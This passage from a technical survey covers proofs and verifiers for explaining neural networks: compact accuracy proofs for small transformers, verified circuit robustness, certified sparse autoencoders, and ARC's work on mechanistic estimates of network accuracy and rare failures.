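| Sub-cubic | Also that much smaller numbers get little attention | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
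| Sub-cubic, without an algebraic trick | The same | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | Also that one pattern describes nearly all the attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank attention, with a faster check of the remaining error | The same | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The algebraic trick keeps a proof from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of the network adds k to a score and another subtracts k, where k can be anything from 0 to 10, so the total effect is always 0. If a proof takes the worst case of each part separately, the first adds 0 and the second subtracts 10, for a total of −10. Moving the shared k from one part to the other before taking the worst cases restores the correct total. In the networks trained to find the largest number, a version of this trick doubled the proven accuracy.

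Gross and colleagues tested 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. They also applied these strategies to another 604 networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

These proofs treat the weights as exact real numbers, so they are not quite complete proofs about the networks as computers run them. Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding to future work.

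### Proof length and understanding

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting the values it leaves unexplained. The brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, so it leaves 2³⁰ values unexplained. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained.

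This correlation is partly built in, because a proof has to check the unexplained values one by one, so leaving fewer of them should make it shorter. The evidence about tightness is more independent. The low-rank proofs treat the attention scores as a table with 64 nearly identical rows, one for each possible last number. The closer a network's table came to this description, the tighter the bound tended to be, even among proofs of the same kind. In the clearest case, the closeness of the match accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

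Across different kinds of proof, however, those that used more understanding gave looser bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that a simplified description nearly always loses something, and the shortest proofs rely on the most simplified descriptions. To compare explanations fairly, we therefore have to consider both the length of the proof and the tightness of its bound.

The proofs also exposed a gap in the explanation. The researchers knew that the output weights copy numbers, but not how they copy 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. They found no way to check the copying with little computation, so they had to multiply the matrices out in full.

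### Small errors that add up

The low-rank proofs had a problem that Gross and colleagues expect to be common. An attention score comes from multiplying four matrices, and after they removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like random noise. In one network, this remainder changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder has little effect.

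The researchers found the figure of 1.85 by multiplying the four remainders together, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Without that multiplication, the proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. A method that multiplies out some of the matrices limits the error to 5.7. A faster method, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights, limits it to 97. With an error that large, the network might give more attention to a number a dozen below the largest than to the largest itself. Replacing the slower method with the faster one reduced the network's proven accuracy from 64% to 29%.

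The gap between the typical and worst-case total error grows with the number of errors. If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum typically has a magnitude of around 100, but the worst case is 10,000. Gross and colleagues call such errors "structureless" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they mostly cancel.

The remainder in this network still contained some unexplained structure, though. When the researchers replaced the remainder's entries with random values of similar sizes, the largest difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual difference, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher.

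### Modular addition as numerical integration

The networks that find the largest number have no MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons, trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that such a network represents numbers as angles. It averages the representations of a and b, which gives half the angle for a + b, and the MLP then doubles that angle. But the earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running the MLP on every input.

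Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), integrated from −π to π

ReLU replaces negative values with 0, k is a frequency the network has learned, and c is a candidate answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to an approximation of the integral.

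This interpretation allows a short proof about the MLP. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit how far their total area can be from the true integral. The computation needed for this limit depends on the number of neurons, not the number of inputs. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proven limits on the error were 48–70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3–5%. The limit is loose mainly because some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps. The resulting errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

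They repeated the analysis on 151 trained networks, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output. In those 100 networks, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies. For those frequencies, the median limit on the MLP's error was 40%, compared with 85% from a simpler calculation that did not use the interpretation. These limits do not apply to the accuracy of the whole network.

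### Rival explanations of group operations

Proofs have also helped to compare explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. There are 120 rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs.

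Chughtai and colleagues (2023) had already claimed that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2024) had claimed instead that neurons respond to families of rearrangements, such as all those that move one particular object to one particular position. Wu and colleagues found that both accounts described real properties of the neurons, but neither fully explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. They claimed that groups of neurons together give each candidate answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the right answer. An idealised network of this kind treats all 14,400 inputs alike, so checking one input is enough to prove its accuracy on all of them.

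The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised network's. If the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 7, the real network must be right too.

Proofs based on the new account established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The lower bound on accuracy was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. A proof based on families of rearrangements gave a bound of 0% for every network.

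When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they often found that the neurons did not fit the new account. In some networks, a direction that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied. In others, part of the group was missing. The networks in which the direction varied also had a higher loss, which is independent evidence that they had learned something different. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks with neither fault.

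Causal interventions had not separated the accounts so clearly. Stander and colleagues had used them to support their explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit.

### Whether noise should count against an explanation

Worst-case proofs can penalise a correct explanation because the weights are noisy. Yip and colleagues' integral describes the MLP to within a few per cent, but the proven limit on the error is more than ten times as large. The result also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The algebraic trick doubled the bound for the largest-number networks without making anyone's account of the mechanism more accurate.

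The penalty makes sense if the goal is a guarantee. Apparent noise might combine harmfully on a few inputs, and if an explanation can't rule this out, we don't know whether the network will fail on them. The unexplained structure in the largest-number network also shows that apparent noise can partly reflect incomplete understanding. But the worst case is too strict a standard for someone who only wants to know how a network usually works. Gross and colleagues suggest using estimates of typical behaviour instead, and other researchers have since developed this approach.

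Wu and colleagues reasonably treat a tight bound from a short proof as strong evidence for an explanation, but do not treat a poor bound as strong evidence against one. They acknowledge that their 0% result for families of rearrangements might be partly due to overly pessimistic steps in their proof. A fair comparison of explanations would require similar effort to prove a tight bound for each, ideally by people who favour it.

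Even a tight bound supports only the claims that the proof relies on. If an explanation also includes a false claim that the proof never uses, the bound will be just as tight.

### Proofs that need less work by hand

Experts had to design each of these proofs for a particular task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a general recipe based on crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but rewrite the activations of several layers using one shared list of features. Let εₗ be a limit on the crosscoder's error at layer l. Then

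εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δₗ is the new error at that layer. If every layer doubles the existing error and adds 1, the limit grows from 1 to 3 to 7, and reaches 1,023 after ten layers. With current crosscoders, the limit is too large to guarantee anything about a full model, though it is informative within a single MLP layer.

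Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once. To reduce these overlaps, the researchers added a penalty for them when training crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. When they kept only the most influential feature at each neuron in one layer, a crosscoder trained with the penalty preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder restored, compared with 10% for one trained without it. Even a proof that guarantees nothing can help researchers find what makes a network hard to explain.

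*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports AI-assisted theorems about one-layer transformers without MLPs. The researchers wrote the proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and an expert checked that the formal statements had their intended meaning. The theorems are about what the architecture can compute, not what a particular network has learned. They could still help researchers determine whether a computation must be spread over several heads or whether that is just one solution training might find.

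*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) has a similar limitation. It proves that three idealised designs for modular addition almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. To apply such a result to a trained network, researchers would also have to bound the distance between the network and the idealised design, as Wu and colleagues did.

Proofs about trained networks remain confined to small models, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). One response is to design or modify transformers so that claims about their circuits are easier to check, as *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes. Another is to rely more on automated verifiers, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do when they search for circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*.

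## Circuits and features checked by verifiers

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property on every input in a region. Engineers mostly use verifiers for safety checks, such as checking whether an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. Researchers have begun to use them on circuits and replacement networks. Unlike hand-built proofs, verifiers don't require anyone to understand the network first.

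### How a verifier works

The user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a description of the outputs that would violate the property. For each layer in turn, the verifier computes a set that is certain to contain every activation the region can produce. If the final set contains no violating output, the property holds for the whole region. But the computed set is usually larger than the true one, so a violating output in it does not show that the property fails.

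Suppose a network computes h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x) and outputs h1 + h2, for x between −1 and 1. The output never exceeds 1. But h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 1, so a verifier that tracks the two ranges separately can prove only that the output is between 0 and 2. Splitting the input range at x = 0 lets it prove the bound of 1, because one of the activations is always 0 in each half. A large network may need too many splits for this to be practical, though, and no known method is fast in every case.

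A verifier can therefore return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system that gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for "unknown" and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with tighter enclosures than the simple ranges above. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Transformers are harder to enclose, and the two in the transformer benchmark had only about 70,000 parameters each.

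### Circuits that stay faithful over a region

Researchers usually check a circuit's faithfulness on a sample of inputs, but a circuit that matches the network on those inputs may not match it on others very close to them. Suppose a network computes h1 = x and h2 = ReLU(x − 1) and outputs h1 + h2. The proposed circuit keeps h1 and sets h2 to 0. Both output 1 at x = 1, but at x = 1.5 the network outputs 2 and the circuit outputs 1.5.

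Hadad and colleagues define two properties that rule out such surprises. A circuit C of a network G is *input-robust* over a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the network, and α is a fixed set of values, such as zeros, for the components outside the circuit. In the example, the circuit is input-robust between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 with a tolerance of 0.5, but not with a tolerance of 0.4.

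A circuit is *patching-robust* if it tolerates a range of replacement values. The circuit's own input stays fixed at some x, while the components outside it take any activations that the network produces on inputs in Z:

‖f_C(x | rest = α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the network can produce on Z

If x is 1 and Z again runs from 0.5 to 1.5, h2 can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The circuit then outputs between 1 and 1.5, so it is patching-robust with a tolerance of 0.5.

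Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network. To check input robustness, they give both halves the same input and use the verifier to check that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. To check patching robustness, they run the full network on any input in Z and feed the activations of its non-circuit components into the copy, which runs on x. The verifier then compares the copy's output with the full network's ordinary output on x. A version with three branches checks both properties at once.

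### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole network is always faithful to itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, using a network with two binary inputs and six nodes:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Since v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the network always outputs x2. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x2 on every input when the nodes outside it are set to 0.

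| Kind | Requirement | Example | What could still be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six nodes | v6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} | v2 and v3 together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} | Nothing, but {v1} is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | {v1} | Nothing |

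Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but by their definition it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The full network is a better example. Tests that remove one edge at a time, such as Shi and colleagues' statistical test of minimality, can likewise miss groups of edges that could be removed together but not individually.

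As in the earlier network with two interchangeable routes, the smallest circuit may not be the best description. The circuit {v1} leaves out v2, but setting v2 to 0 in the full network changes the output whenever x1 is 1.

### Searching for a circuit

Each time a search algorithm considers removing components, it has to ask the verifier whether the remaining circuit is still faithful. These queries take most of the time, so stronger forms of minimality cost more. For a network with 72 components, the largest number in the experiments, the options are:

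- **Binary search** needs at most 7 queries and finds a quasi-minimal circuit.
- **A single pass** tries to remove each component once, which takes 72 queries. In general, it guarantees only that the search encounters a quasi-minimal circuit along the way.
- **Repeated passes** continue until no single component can go. They take up to 72 + 71 + … + 1 = 2,628 queries and find a locally minimal circuit.

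A single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network is not monotonic, because {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and activations from different inputs can always occur together on some single input. Most networks cannot meet the last condition, because their later activations depend on earlier ones.

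Monotonicity also makes it possible to find the smallest faithful circuit without trying every circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one of them. Suppose a network needs component C and either A or B. Its smallest blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}, and the smallest circuits that contain a component from each are {A, C} and {B, C}. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If a circuit of that size passes the verifier, it is the smallest possible.

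Hadad and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, listing blocking sets of up to three neurons. Even with that limit, this took thousands of queries per image. In some cases, the single pass had already found a circuit of the smallest possible size.

### Verified and sampled circuits compared

The main experiments used four small vision networks, each with 8 to 72 components (neurons or convolutional filters). Hadad and colleagues ran the single-pass search in two ways. The sampling version checked each removal on three images, and the verified version checked it on a region around each of those images. They then used the verifier to test whether the sampled circuits were also input-robust.

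| Task | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size of verified circuit | Time to find verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

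All the verified circuits were robust by construction. They were only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling, so a few extra components were enough to make them reliable across the region. Sampling took less than a second, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because it used only three images and tested none near them.

The results also depend on the size of the region. For handwritten digits, increasing its radius from 0.005 to 0.05 reduced the share of sampled circuits that were robust from 46% to 0%. It also nearly doubled the size of the verified circuits, from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network.

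The results also depend on how error is measured. The main experiments on classifiers limited the change in the right answer's score, so a circuit could still give a different answer from the network. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the right answer to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits for handwritten digits were robust. Under this requirement, the verified circuits had 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.

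Of the circuits found by the comparison searches, which replaced activations with zeros or averages, only 33–63% were patching-robust, depending on the task and the replacement. The verified search found circuits of about the same size, and smaller ones for handwritten digits. But its circuits for photographs kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they barely simplified the network. The verifier ran out of time on 31% of the checks for that task, and the reported percentages exclude those cases.

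A circuit can be robust to changes in its inputs and still depend on which examples researchers used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this without a verifier. The method runs an existing circuit search many times on random subsets of the examples and keeps the components that the search selects almost every time. If each example has a 90% chance of being left out and a component must appear in more than 95% of the runs, then a component that is kept is guaranteed to stay in the circuit after any five additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

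This method works on much larger models, including GPT-2 Small, because it only has to rerun the search. But it guarantees only that the selection is stable, not that it is correct.

### Certifying a replacement network

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a verifier to parts of language models. They ask how far an SAE or transcoder can depart from the part of the model it stands in for when someone rewords a sentence. For a region of activations at one layer, they call the replacement *δ-equivalent* to the model if every activation h in the region satisfies

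‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an SAE, or ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest error in any coordinate. As in the paired encoding for circuits, the original and its replacement receive the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that no coordinate of the difference between their outputs exceeds δ. Repeating this with different values of δ gives the smallest limit that the verifier can prove. A separate search for the worst point in the region finds an error that actually occurs, so the true maximum lies between that error and the proven limit.

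Ladner and Althoff built each region by rewording a sentence in several ways, recording the activations at one later word, and taking the smallest box that contained all of these activations. The mildest paraphrases replaced one word with a synonym, and a language model wrote the strongest by rephrasing the sentence. Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, so a guarantee for the whole box is stricter than one for the paraphrases alone.

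The researchers first searched each box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from those on the original sentence. They measured overlap as the number of features in both top-20 sets divided by the number in at least one. For the GPT-2 SAE, the average overlap across layers was 0.37 with one synonym and 0.13 with a full rephrasing, or about 11 and 5 shared features out of 20. The SAE was the least stable of the nine replacement networks they tested. The GPT-2 transcoder had overlaps of 0.79 and 0.54.

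These changes do not show that the SAE is unfaithful. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases, so some features probably should change. An SAE whose leading features never changed would have perfect overlap, but we would learn nothing about the model from it. Ladner and Althoff therefore treat the overlap as informative only if the replacement is also close to the original.

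At layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven upper bound on the SAE's error was typically below 1, about the size of the change the paraphrases made to the residual stream itself. The bounds were much higher in later layers. Loose enclosures don't fully explain this, because the search for the worst point also found larger errors there.

### Retraining for a tighter guarantee

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set that encloses its possible errors. This made the proven limit about 90% tighter and reduced the average number of active features on the original sentences from 74 to 14.

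The limit is still large after retraining. In one set of results for the retrained SAE, the median limit was about 50, while the box of paraphrases typically extended less than 1 from its centre in any coordinate. Retraining also raised the median limit near the original sentence, from 11 to 30 for a box extending only 0.01 in each direction. The retrained SAE handles rewording better but seems to reconstruct the original activations less accurately.

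The verifier can also prove that a feature stays among the most active. It calculates the lowest and highest strength that each feature can have anywhere in the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest strength. For example, suppose four features have strengths in the ranges 5–7, 3–6, 2–4 and 0–1. The first is certain to stay in the top two, because only one other feature can reach 5. The second is not certain to, because two others can reach 3.

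By this test, only 2 or 3 of the retrained SAE's 20 leading features were certain to remain. Others may remain in practice, since the test allows every competing feature to reach its highest strength at once. But very few features can currently support an interpretation that provably survives rewording.

### From one layer to a whole model

All these guarantees cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff obtained their boxes by running paraphrases through the model, so they did not prove that every rewording leads to activations inside the box. Enclosing the activations from the input onward would prove it, but the enclosures become too loose along the way. Ladner and Althoff instead propose to verify each block separately, then check that every output of one block falls within the box assumed for the next. They have not yet done this, and at layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, their boxes are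 about five times too small.

A statistical guarantee can take the rest of the model into account. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, run the model with an SAE's reconstruction at one layer and measure the loss on new text. They use only SAE features that were active on a separate sample of text. With high probability, the original model's average loss is then at most

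loss with the SAE + average change in loss + Δη + a margin for sampling error

Here η is the share of texts that need a feature missing from the earlier sample, and Δ is the range of possible losses. The limit was informative for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, later layers gave better limits, whereas Ladner and Althoff's limits got worse with depth in the models they tested. The two results are compatible because an error in a late layer passes through fewer layers before the output, so it has less opportunity to grow and affect it.

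Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a limit informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is an easy standard to meet. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. If the model's own loss were 5 bits and the SAE raised it to 8, the first two terms would add up to 8 + 3 = 11 bits. The limit could still be below 15.6 bits, even though the SAE had made the model's predictions much worse.

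## Explanations as calculated estimates of a network's accuracy

Worst-case proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network, but this minimum is often far below the true accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, instead looks for the best estimate of the accuracy, without a guarantee. Its researchers propose that explaining why a trained network performs well means calculating its average performance from its weights.

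The approach grew out of *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether there is a general way to estimate quantities by deduction when nobody can prove their exact values. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a network raises an alarm only when two neurons both fire, and each fires on 10% of inputs. The first estimate of the alarm rate is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If someone then finds from the weights that both neurons respond to the same thing, the estimate rises towards 10%. From the two firing rates alone, one could prove only that the alarm rate is between 0% and 10%.

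ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the structure of the network. The usual alternative, random sampling, generalises from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function that takes strings of n bits. A rough calculation suggests that the function's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator changes the estimate only for the 100 tested inputs and returns 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 when n is large. If the function does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that there is a short explanation for this, and the estimator may return 1 only after receiving that explanation.

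### Two tests for an estimate

A mechanistic estimate can be useless. For example, if a network has to choose between 10 numbers, we can estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) therefore describes two ways to judge an estimate.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Suppose a network is right on 95% of inputs. Running it on 1,000 random inputs gives an estimate with an average squared error of 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000, so it is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if it gets at least that close with no more computation. Any method could be close for a single network by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to its weights or by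 retraining it from different random starts.

The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much of a network's performance still looks like a coincidence after the explanation. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 1,000 coin flips all landing heads, or 1,000 bits. If we find 40 yes-or-no facts about the weights that together guarantee a perfect score, the total falls to 40 bits, which is the surprise of the facts themselves. Checking the answers one at a time would leave the total at 1,000 bits.

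ARC says that we fully understand a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random networks amounts to 10 bits. Training searches in a more complicated way, so its bits of optimisation are much harder to calculate.

### A network with ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number x at a time and update their activations h:

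h ← ReLU(A·h + B·x)

After the last number, they multiply h by a third set of weights, C, to get a score for each position. The position with the highest score is the answer.

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand, in which one neuron holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after the network reads both numbers. The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the reverse. On the input (3, 5), the neurons hold 2 and 0 and the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

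The trained network has weights with the same signs, but their sizes are slightly off. If we plot x₀ and x₁ on two axes, rays from the origin divide the plane into six wedges. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges only one neuron is active at the end, and the answer is always right. Both neurons are active in the other two, which lie along the line x₀ = x₁ on opposite sides of the origin. There the answer is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal, and the trained weights make them equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

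The network therefore changes its answer along a line that is very slightly tilted from x₀ = x₁, and it makes mistakes only on inputs between the two. The gap on each side of the origin has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. The inputs come from a normal distribution that favours no direction, so the error rate is the total angle of the two gaps divided by a full circle, 2π:

(2/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

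The measured error rate is very close to the calculated one. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to reach similar precision.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- **14 bits** for the signs of the 10 weights and for whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- **4 bits** for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four wedges with one active neuron.
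- **22 bits** for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits. The 4 bits seem unnecessary, because the ratio a₀/a₁ in each of those wedges is the size of one of the weights in A, which the first item already compares with 1. Either way, ARC thinks the total plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to push the coefficients together. But ARC did not calculate the amount of optimisation, and the only firm limit it gives is the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 if each of the 10 weights used the common 32 bits. The claim of full understanding is therefore much less exact than the error rate.

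### Why 432 parameters were too many

Checking every wedge works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network reads three numbers, has four neurons and 32 parameters, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC's researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between its parts. They produced two estimates of its accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, but are less sure than they are about the smaller one. They also used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

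The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads 10 numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers could no longer go through its regions, so they looked for features. Two neurons, numbers 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far, as long as it is positive. After some rescaling, their updates are approximately

n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄) and n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it, so their sum is the running maximum. On the list 3, 5, 4, the pair (n₂, n₄) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), and the sum is 3, then 5, then 5.

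Neurons 1, 6 and 7 use these values to compare the latest number with other maxima. Neuron 7 computes the maximum of the whole list so far, minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest one. At the end of 3, 5, 4, neuron 7 holds 5 − 4 = 1 and neuron 6 holds 4 − 4 = 0. They differ because removing the 5 lowers the maximum from 5 to 4. Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for this task because removing the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

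This covers five of the 16 neurons, which would be good progress by the standards of most interpretability research. Most of the other 11 have denser connections. The researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the version they built by hand. They also had no way to track the errors in their approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complicated. Most importantly, although they had a design that would solve the task, they could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of how often the trained network solves it, which is 95.3% of the time.

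ARC published the networks during a debate about how ambitious interpretability should be, and challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically as efficiently as sampling does. The challenge appears to be open still. A fuller description of the features would not meet the challenge if it relied on correlations measured by running the network, because researchers have to deduce those correlations from the weights. Later in 2026, ARC wrote that good mechanistic estimates were still hard to design for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

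### The matching sampling principle

ARC's interest in such estimates comes from events too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a program labels a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the weights show that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

ARC points out that estimating this probability by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ inputs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million. But the second method depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. An estimator that presumed independence and missed the connection would be wrong in the case where an error matters most.

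ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, if they have a suitable explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture and θ its weights. The network's input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and the aim is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

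1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. G is as accurate as sampling, on average over random contexts:

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x(M_θ(c, x)) ]

3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.1, for example, G has about as much time as 100 runs of the network take, and it has to be as accurate as the average of those runs.

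ARC's first version of the principle had no context, so the explanation could simply state the network's average output and G could repeat it. This would satisfy the requirements on time and accuracy without describing any of the network's structure. Adding a random context c prevents this because G must then estimate an average for each value of c. If c has 20 bits, there are about a million averages, and an explanation about as long as a 432-parameter network is too short to list them. It has to contain something about how the network turns contexts into outputs.

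The third requirement is harder to fix, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Without that requirement the principle would be trivial, since random sampling meets the other two. ARC suggests checking whether a method avoids random and pseudorandom samples, but admits that this rule of thumb is not entirely correct.

A mechanistic estimator may still run the network on some inputs. ARC gives the example of a logic circuit with 100 input bits. A rough calculation puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. The difference may arise because some gates share inputs, in which case the explanation can include the resulting correlation. Or it may be that only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. No structural reason accounts for the 49%, so the explanation specifies which bits matter and the estimator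 tries all 1,024 settings. If it can try only 512, its error will be only slightly lower than that of sampling. This is why ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general, although it expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

The conjecture also leaves open how to find the explanation. In a second version, a separate algorithm monitors the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it, in a similar amount of time. Developers could then estimate a model's rare failures by paying about twice as much to train it.

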